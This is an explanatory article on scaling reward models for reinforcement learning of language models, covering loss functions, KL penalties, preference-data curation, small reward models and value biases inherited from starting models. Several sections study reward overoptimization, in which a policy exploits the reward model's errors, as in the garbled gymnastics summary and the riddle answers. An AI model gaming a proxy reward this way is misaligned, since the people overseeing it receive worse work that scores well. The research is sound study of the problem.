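# Scaling reward models for reinforcement learning of language models

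## Reward models and what scaling them means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number estimating how good the answer is. During training, a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person, or another AI model, has marked the better of two answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

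Reinforcement learning is no longer a small final step in building a language model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the estimated share going to pretraining on text fell from 67% to 7%, while the share going to reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. Some of this later training needs no reward model because a verifier, such as a unit test or the known solution to a math problem, can check the answer directly. Essays, translations and advice have no such check, so training on them can only be as good as the reward model's scores.

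Developers usually make a reward model by briefly fine-tuning a finished language model on comparisons between responses. Several research groups have proposed training reward models at large scale too. Whether that is worth the extra compute depends on how much a briefly fine-tuned reward model already gets from the language model it starts from.

### From language model to reward model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts its parameters, which number in the billions, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The optimizer minimizes the loss, here the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning this way, but the objective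 is to imitate text, good or bad. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the example of a model that makes up facts when it is unsure, as a human writer might.

Developers make a reward model by copying a language model and changing what it outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, started from a language model because a reward model needs to understand language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started from a model that already summarized Reddit posts and added a "linear head", which produces one number from a weighted sum of the network's final internal state. The head adds a few thousand parameters to a network with billions. They then trained the network on 64,832 preference pairs, each with two summaries of the same post and a label marking the better one.

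People disagree about such things, so the training formula deals in probabilities. It comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick A about 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the optimizer makes only a small correction. If the judge picked B, the loss is 1.70, and the optimizer pushes B's score up and A's down about four and a half times as hard. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same result, since only the gap matters. A single score therefore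 means nothing until somebody fixes a zero point, which Stiennon and colleagues did by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The conventional reward model is a pretrained language model with a score head, trained on preference pairs. It has proved hard to improve by changing the loss function. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested several alternative losses and got the best results from the standard one. The theoretical justification for the model is weaker than its empirical record. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem justifies putting preferences on a single scale if they are, among other things, complete and transitive. But human preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and mix several qualities, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out.

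### What reinforcement learning does with the score

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term also used for any language model treated as a source of answers. In the summarization project, the policy wrote about a million summaries, each of a single post. The reward model scored each complete summary, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

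The reward model's score is a proxy for answer quality, and it is reliable only for answers that resemble those in the comparison data. Training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer is called overoptimization. OpenAI's researchers did this deliberately with a policy that summarized posts, to find where the score stopped being reliable. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

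The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_0$ is the policy it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the trained policy gives some answer 20 times as often as the original did, the logarithm is 3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 2.0 counts as 1.7. Stiennon and colleagues name two purposes for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned.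 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token and gives mitigating overoptimization as the reason.

Projects differ in how much of this precaution they need. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a penalty coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1, and the paper says it may have been unnecessary.

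Errors in the score matter so much because the best policy under this objective depends exponentially on the score. That policy is exactly the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and they score 2.0 and 0.5, the higher-scoring answer becomes 20 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about three million times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Overrating an answer by half a point at $\beta = 0.1$ also multiplies its probability by an extra factor of about 150 before rescaling.

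A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers and the one with the highest reward score is kept. Researchers use this method to test reward models with little compute, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Raising N has a similar effect to lowering $\beta$, because a wider search finds more good answers but also more that the reward model overrates.

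### Four senses of scaling

"Scaling a reward model" can mean four things, and an experiment on one of them may say little about the others.

One way to scale a reward model is to give it more parameters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Among those built on Qwen3, a family of open language models, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 for the smallest to 79.3 for the largest. Part of such a gain comes from pretraining, since larger starting models have usually also been pretrained with more compute.

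One way to scale a reward model is to train it on more preference labels. The 2020 dataset had 64,832 comparisons, while the reward models for Meta's Llama 2 used roughly 2.9 million and Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million. Datasets as large as Skywork's depend on machine labeling. Human annotators took part only in the first stage of that project, which gathered about a million pairs, and language models and reward models did the rest of the selecting and labeling. The number of labels alone is a poor guide to a reward model's quality. For the first Skywork-Reward, the same team cut a pool of about 378,000 pairs to 81,973, and the larger of the two resulting models ranked first on RewardBench, then the standard leaderboard.

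Reward pretraining is a large training stage that a reward model can go through before it is trained on labeled data. It uses a signal that needs no new human labels, which can come from votes on public forums or from raw text. POLAR, the method of Dou and colleagues, trains a network to tell whether two answers came from the same language model.

A reward model can also use more computation per score. A conventional one processes the answer once and outputs a number. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and also tried taking the majority of 5 or 16 separate verdicts.

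Dou and colleagues call the conventional reward models they compare with POLAR "non-pre-trained", meaning that they lack POLAR's kind of pretraining. The term is literally wrong, because all of those models began as pretrained language models and kept what they had learned. POLAR also began with ordinary pretraining. Its 7-billion-parameter version started as an InternLM2.5 language model already trained on 4.0 trillion tokens, and reward pretraining added 3.6 trillion more.

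The disagreement is about whether to spend more compute on training a reward model to compare answers, beyond what was spent on pretraining its starting model. One argument for doing so, roughly the one Dou and colleagues make, is that predicting the next token never requires a model to compare two answers, and that labels are too few and too inconsistent to teach the skill in general. The opposing argument is that the starting model already has most of what a reward model needs, such as the ability to tell whether a proof is valid or a date is correct, and that a modest number of labels is enough to bring it out. If so, the extra compute would do more good in a larger starting model. Both arguments are plausible, and only measurements at similar compute can decide between them.

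### What training costs and what it buys

To put such different kinds of training on one scale, researchers convert them into arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. Passing one token through a network with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. Training on $D$ tokens therefore costs

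$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the first Skywork-Reward dataset, the average prompt has 96 tokens and the average answer has 527. The reward model processes the prompt once with each answer, so it processes about 1,250 tokens per preference pair and 102 million for the whole dataset. The table applies the rule to a model with 7 billion parameters and assumes that the pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 have the same average length.

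| Training stage | Labeled pairs | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Skywork-Reward data | 81,973 | 0.1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fine-tuning, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 26 million | 32 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reward pretraining, POLAR-7B | none | 3.6 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Ordinary pretraining before POLAR-7B | none | 4.0 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |

One pass over the small dataset takes about a forty-thousandth of the compute used for the preceding ordinary pretraining. Even training on 26 million pairs takes less than 1%. But POLAR's reward pretraining nearly doubles the total compute, not counting what other language models use to generate its training text.

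Scoring also takes compute. At $2N$ operations per token, a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model uses about 9 trillion operations to score one prompt and answer of average length. A million such scores take twice as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning on the small dataset. A generative reward model of the same size that first produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning would use another 14 trillion operations per judgment.

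Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss or performance to model size, data or compute. The most common form is the power law, $y = ax^b$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, provided that data and compute are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters thus cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many. The improvement is slow but regular, so a developer can fit the line to small models and predict roughly how well a large one will perform.

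A later version of the formula, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) sets out, adds a floor:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty), and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss on preference labels must have a similar floor. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and scaling a reward model cannot help it predict any randomness in the labels. Since $C \approx 6ND$, using more parameters on a fixed compute budget means training on fewer tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the split with the lowest loss "compute optimal".

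Some scaling laws are not power laws. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the gains from reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Scaling results also depend on whether they measure a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons, its accuracy on a benchmark or the quality of the policy it trains. The first two take far fewer resources to measure than the third, and any one of the three can improve without the others. When the Skywork-Reward-V2 team compared 31 open reward models, scores on RewardBench had risen from about 80 to above 90 with no consistent improvement on seven newer benchmarks.

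## What the starting model and the preference labels contribute

In principle, a conventional reward model gets its knowledge from the language model it is initialized from and its preferences from the labels. Researchers have tested this by varying the starting model or the labels while keeping the other fixed. Better labels and better starting models both raise accuracy by a lot. But the reward model also inherits preferences from the starting model, and ordinary amounts of labeled data do not always remove them.

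### Early trends in data and model size

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The reward models' accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with both data and model size. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so repeating the gain by adding data would require as many new comparisons as the researchers already had.

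The trend fit the results only loosely. It was steadier for helpfulness or harmlessness data alone than for the mixture, and more irregular for the summary comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. Every model had already gone through a round of reward pretraining, so the curves do not show the effect of the labels alone. The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

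What the labels covered also mattered. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. This makes sense because a refusal is usually the least helpful reply and often the least harmful one. Training on both kinds of label fixed the problem, and larger models were less affected by an uneven mix. Liu and colleagues later found the same effect in a reward model trained only on public harmlessness comparisons. It correctly predicted people's votes on chatbot answers 41.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

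### Curating 26 million preference pairs

By 2025, public datasets held tens of millions of preference pairs, but pooling them did not help. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each popular dataset and another on all of them combined. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4 on seven benchmarks, and the model trained on the combination averaged 68.9. In their Skywork-Reward-V2 project, they tried to separate the useful labels from the bad ones.

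The team collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models. Language models then added notes to the pairs for the first stage, such as the type of task, how controversial the choice was and what a good answer would need. After starting from about 80,000 pairs, the team ran eight rounds of the following procedure:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labeled and tested it on pairs that people had labeled.
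2. For each human-labeled pair, a search program fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool, and it fetched more where the reward model had done badly. If the reward model had picked the wrong answer, the program fetched up to eight. If it had given the right answer a probability of 0.6, the limit was four, and at 0.9 it was one.
3. A group of language models labeled the new pairs and combined their verdicts. Their prompts included similar pairs with the human labels attached, as examples to follow.

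The human annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

The second stage filtered the rest of the pool using two reward models from the first stage: the most accurate one and a "gold" one trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a pair only if the original label agreed with the gold model and with either the most accurate model or the language-model judges. The language models judged a pair only when the most accurate reward model disagreed with its label, which saved a great deal of computation. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

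The team used an early version of the pool to compare several treatments of the data. The table shows average benchmark scores for the first stage.

| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data only | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
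| Filtering with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the reward model trained on the starting data. With curation, the second stage produced the largest gains. Many of the discarded pairs were also useful once the team swapped the "better" and "worse" labels. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of the labels it had reversed. This suggests that the public datasets contained many wrong labels.

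Human work was a small part of the total but had a large effect. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Liu and colleagues put the number of fully verified pairs at under 500,000, less than 2% of the final data. But the pace they report, 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, would give only about 100,000 in that time. People were not especially good judges without help. In a separate test, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and by 3.2 points when they had the notes, search engines and language models.

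### Small models with good labels

With this data, small reward models outscored much larger, older ones. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 on the seven benchmarks. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, using about a fortieth of the compute per score. It scored lower than the larger model only on the two versions of RewardBench. In an early training run, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the 70-billion-parameter one after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the data then available.

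Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same labels. Among the models built on Meta's Llama 3 family, the average score rose from 72.3 at 1 billion parameters to 77.1 at 3 billion and 85.8 at 8 billion. The comparison with the 70-billion model therefore shows how poor the older labels were.

Part of the small models' strength also came from the much larger language models that labeled the preference data, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Fine-tuning in effect copied the larger models' judgment into the small ones. When Liu and colleagues had all the labelers judge the benchmarks together, the group averaged 86.0, almost exactly the score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

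The gains carried over to policies trained with the new reward model. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of chat prompts. Its average score was 33.2 before reinforcement learning. Training with the previous Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the score to 31.6, while training with the new one raised it to 40.9. A policy built on Qwen2.5 averaged 40.0 before reinforcement learning, 45.9 after training with the old reward model, and 52.3 after training with the new one.

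Some of the improvement may come from the preference pairs' resemblance to the benchmarks, since both favor clear-cut comparisons. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The language models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective. The resemblance cannot explain all of the improvement, because the 8-billion-parameter model also predicted ordinary users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 77.3% of the time, against 64.2% for the old 70-billion-parameter model.

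### Labels from ordinary conversations

People who use chatbots often reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) turned such reactions into labels, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% were no use for this because they expressed no opinion on the previous answer, while 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

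The team used the language model gpt-oss-120b to sort the reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They also counted neutral messages as positive if they were close to a positive one in both topic and time, which added about 12,000 positive examples. They then dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 answers, each graded from 1 to 4.

Because each answer has its own grade, the reward model does not need preference pairs. It estimates the probability that the grade $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

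$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected grade. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has the same meaning for every prompt. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at separating well-received from badly received answers across 948 different exchanges. The test favored it somewhat, since the same procedure produced both the test labels and its training labels.

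WildReward and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model both started from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, so we can compare their very different sources of labels on the same starting model. WildReward scored lower on RewardBench (86.0 to 93.7) and at predicting Chatbot Arena votes (62.5 to 70.6). But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, WildReward scored 69.7 and Skywork 70.1, even though Skywork had about 140 times as many labels. The users' complaints in WildReward's data seem to be good evidence against answers that look impressive but are wrong.

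Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and their annoyance looks like evidence of a bad answer. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data, and their results suggest that a few hundred labels can decide how a reward model treats a whole class of requests. Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognizing proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, as one would expect if it had learned to score refusals low.

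Having more users also helped. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the one with ten times as many distinct users consistently gave the better reward model. More data from the same number of users helped too. A company with a popular chatbot can get enormous quantities of this kind of label.

Peng and colleagues used the resulting rewards to improve a finished model, Llama 3.1 Instruct. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers.

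### How small a reward model can be

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate reward models for chat, reasoning and safety, each with 400 million parameters. They started from ModernBERT, a network that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The input contains a problem, two answers and the sentence "The better option is choice", followed by a blank that the model fills in. Pan compared these models on RewardBench with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024.

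| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One generalist, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion parameters | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On reasoning, the tiny specialist matched a model 175 times its size. Its best version used a method that changes only a limited part of the network, and Pan takes this as a sign that the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. That fits the argument against reward pretraining. But the comparison is uneven because the specialists saw both answers at once, while the large model had to score each separately. Reinforcement learning also needs scores for many answers, and comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, while scoring them separately takes eight.

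The generalist's much lower scores suggest that small networks have trouble learning many kinds of judgment at once. Chat was the weakest area even for the specialists. Pan suspects that the large models had an advantage there from earlier training on conversations, and one pass over conversational data raised her chat specialist's score to 83.9.

Small models do much worse when they get no such training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports a 41% drop in performance on RewardBench 2 when developers simply ask language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer for a verdict. The paper's explanation is that small models are better at writing answers than at judging them. Labels can make up much of the difference. After training on the 26 million Skywork pairs, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 61.3 on this benchmark, not far below GPT-4o's 64.9 as a judge.

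### How much the starting model matters

Most developers use whichever starting model is popular. In late 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench came from the Llama 3 family. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether other starting models work better. They fine-tuned 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same small set of labels and chose the best learning rate for each. Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

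The order was different with far more labels. Liu and colleagues trained several starting models on their curated set of 26 million labels. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, Gemma 2 with 9 billion averaged 82.8, Qwen3 with 8 billion averaged 79.3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion averaged 75.4. The starting model therefore still mattered with this much data, with a range of about ten points among these four. Llama also came first on RewardBench. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the two teams used different labels and training settings as well as different amounts of data. Still, choosing a starting model from a small test with few labels may lead to the wrong choice for a large training run.

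Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for ways to predict, without training, which starting models would make accurate reward models. Scores on several ordinary language-model benchmarks correlated strongly with reward-model accuracy (0.8 or above) but were poor at identifying the few best candidates. A formula that combined parameter count with scores on tests of coding, instruction following and toxicity recognition did better. This supports the view that a reward model draws on general abilities its starting model already has.

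In their experiment most relevant to reward pretraining, Ahrabian and colleagues used the intermediate versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All versions began as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same preference labels to turn each version into a reward model, then tested it on RewardBench.

| Last stage before reward-model training | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
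|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiers | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points without any extra preference labels for the reward model. So pretraining on text either fails to teach something a reward model needs or teaches it in a form that is hard to use with few labels. The next two stages took away 4.0 points, even though one of them trained on preferences. Learning to produce preferred answers is apparently different from learning to recognize them. These results come from one family of checkpoints and a small set of labels, and more labels might shrink the differences.

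### Values that come with the starting model

A reward model inherits more from its starting model than benchmark accuracy measures. Two reward models can agree on which of two proofs is right and still differ on questions that have no right answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading reward models, some built on Llama 3 and some on Google's Gemma 2.

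One study used questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answers are so short, it is possible to score and rank every word of interest. The study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To classify the answers, it used a psychology dictionary that marks words as concerning "agency", meaning individual goals and achievement, or "communion", meaning relationships with other people. "Success" and "freedom" are agency words, while "love" and "friends" are communion words.

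Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the difference reflects values. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, but it was easier to see at the top of the rankings. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, yet one gave its highest score to a version of "Love" and the other to a version of "Freedom".

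The same pattern appeared in the starting models before any reward training, both in the chat versions and in the versions fresh from pretraining. To compare them more fully, Christian and colleagues took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ can be any two language models and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. On its own, the logarithm gives extreme values to words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. They then ranked about 85,500 tokens by the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama. "Freedom" came first, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all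 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size. A larger starting model is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

To see whether labels could remove the difference, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed only during about the first third of training, and never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data helped, but mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the labels had little effect.

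Qwen2.5, a third starting model, favored communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen2.5 and Llama did not shrink during training on the Skywork pairs, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that group had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

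These experiments cover small models, one-word answers and a few dimensions of value. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network frozen. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference. Nobody has yet run the test on reward models trained with tens of millions of labels, such as Skywork-Reward-V2. The gap probably persists because most preference pairs concern things like correctness and clarity, so training on them does little to change how the reward model scores answers about love and freedom.

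Both preferences are a concern because developers never chose them and reinforcement learning can amplify them, though neither is an error. The KL penalty doesn't protect against this if the policy comes from the same family as the reward model, because it keeps the policy close to a model with the same preference.

### Implications for reward pretraining

Changing the starting model while keeping the labels fixed moved average scores by about ten points. Human-guided curation raised scores by several points more than machine filtering of the same starting data. If a reward-pretrained model beats a conventional one by five points, a better starting model or cleaner labels could explain the whole difference. A fair test of reward pretraining therefore has to use the same starting model and the same labels for both reward models.

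The Tulu results are consistent with an extra training stage helping, since supervised fine-tuning made the same labels much more useful. They also show that an extra stage can do harm, even if it involves preferences. The effect depends largely on whether the pretraining signal resembles the judgments that the reward model will later make.

The effect of reward pretraining on values could depend on the source of its training signal, and a small set of labels may not be able to undo it. If the signal comes from text written by language models, training could reinforce those models' leanings along with their abilities. Votes from a large and varied public might instead dilute the leanings of any one starting model, though they would bring in the voters' tastes. Christian and colleagues did not test any reward-pretrained models, but their method could measure the effect with little work, since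 it only requires scoring the same one-word answers before and after reward pretraining.

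## How the number of labels limits gains from reinforcement learning

The most important property of a set of preference labels is how much it can improve a policy. That improvement depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from and how hard the policy optimizes the score. Researchers worked out the effect of optimization in 2022 and proposed a formula for the effect of labels in 2026. By that formula, a hundred times as many labels may raise the limit on a policy's improvement by only about a fifth. But the proof assumes that a label on one answer gives no information about any other, and reward pretraining is supposed to improve generalization from labeled answers to new ones.

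### Measuring overoptimization with a gold evaluator

Studying overoptimization with human judges would be expensive because it would require new judgments at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of them to train proxies, which are smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy's score and used the gold evaluator to check whether the answers had improved.

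One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold evaluator scored 0.48. Among 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold evaluator rated above the sponge, so the gold evaluator's scores can be odd too.

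Results for single prompts jump around like this, but the averages follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast real quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, using natural logarithms, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-N quality using data up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

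The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the largest gain is 1.25, at $d = 2.5$. This is a divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$, or about 1,400 answers. Searching through more than that lowers the gain. Halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed would double the largest gain.

Larger proxies did better with the same 90,000 labels. Both best-of-N constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed the same and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike those in the training data, so larger proxies apparently judged unfamiliar answers better. The number of labels was not the only limit on the policy, since a better starting model also raised the peak.

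Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In theory, some caution about the reward model should help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes cases in which a policy fails if it simply maximizes the fitted reward, but succeeds if that reward is lowered for answers that are rare in the data.

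The reinforcement learning formula also holds for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Why the effect of data remained unclear

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more labels gave higher gold scores, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same set four times brought no improvement.

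But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a simple curve as the number of labels grew, so the researchers gave no formula for the relationship. One likely reason is the narrow range of label counts. The full 90,000 labels are only 45 times the 2,000-label threshold, while the largest proxy was 1,000 times the size of the smallest.

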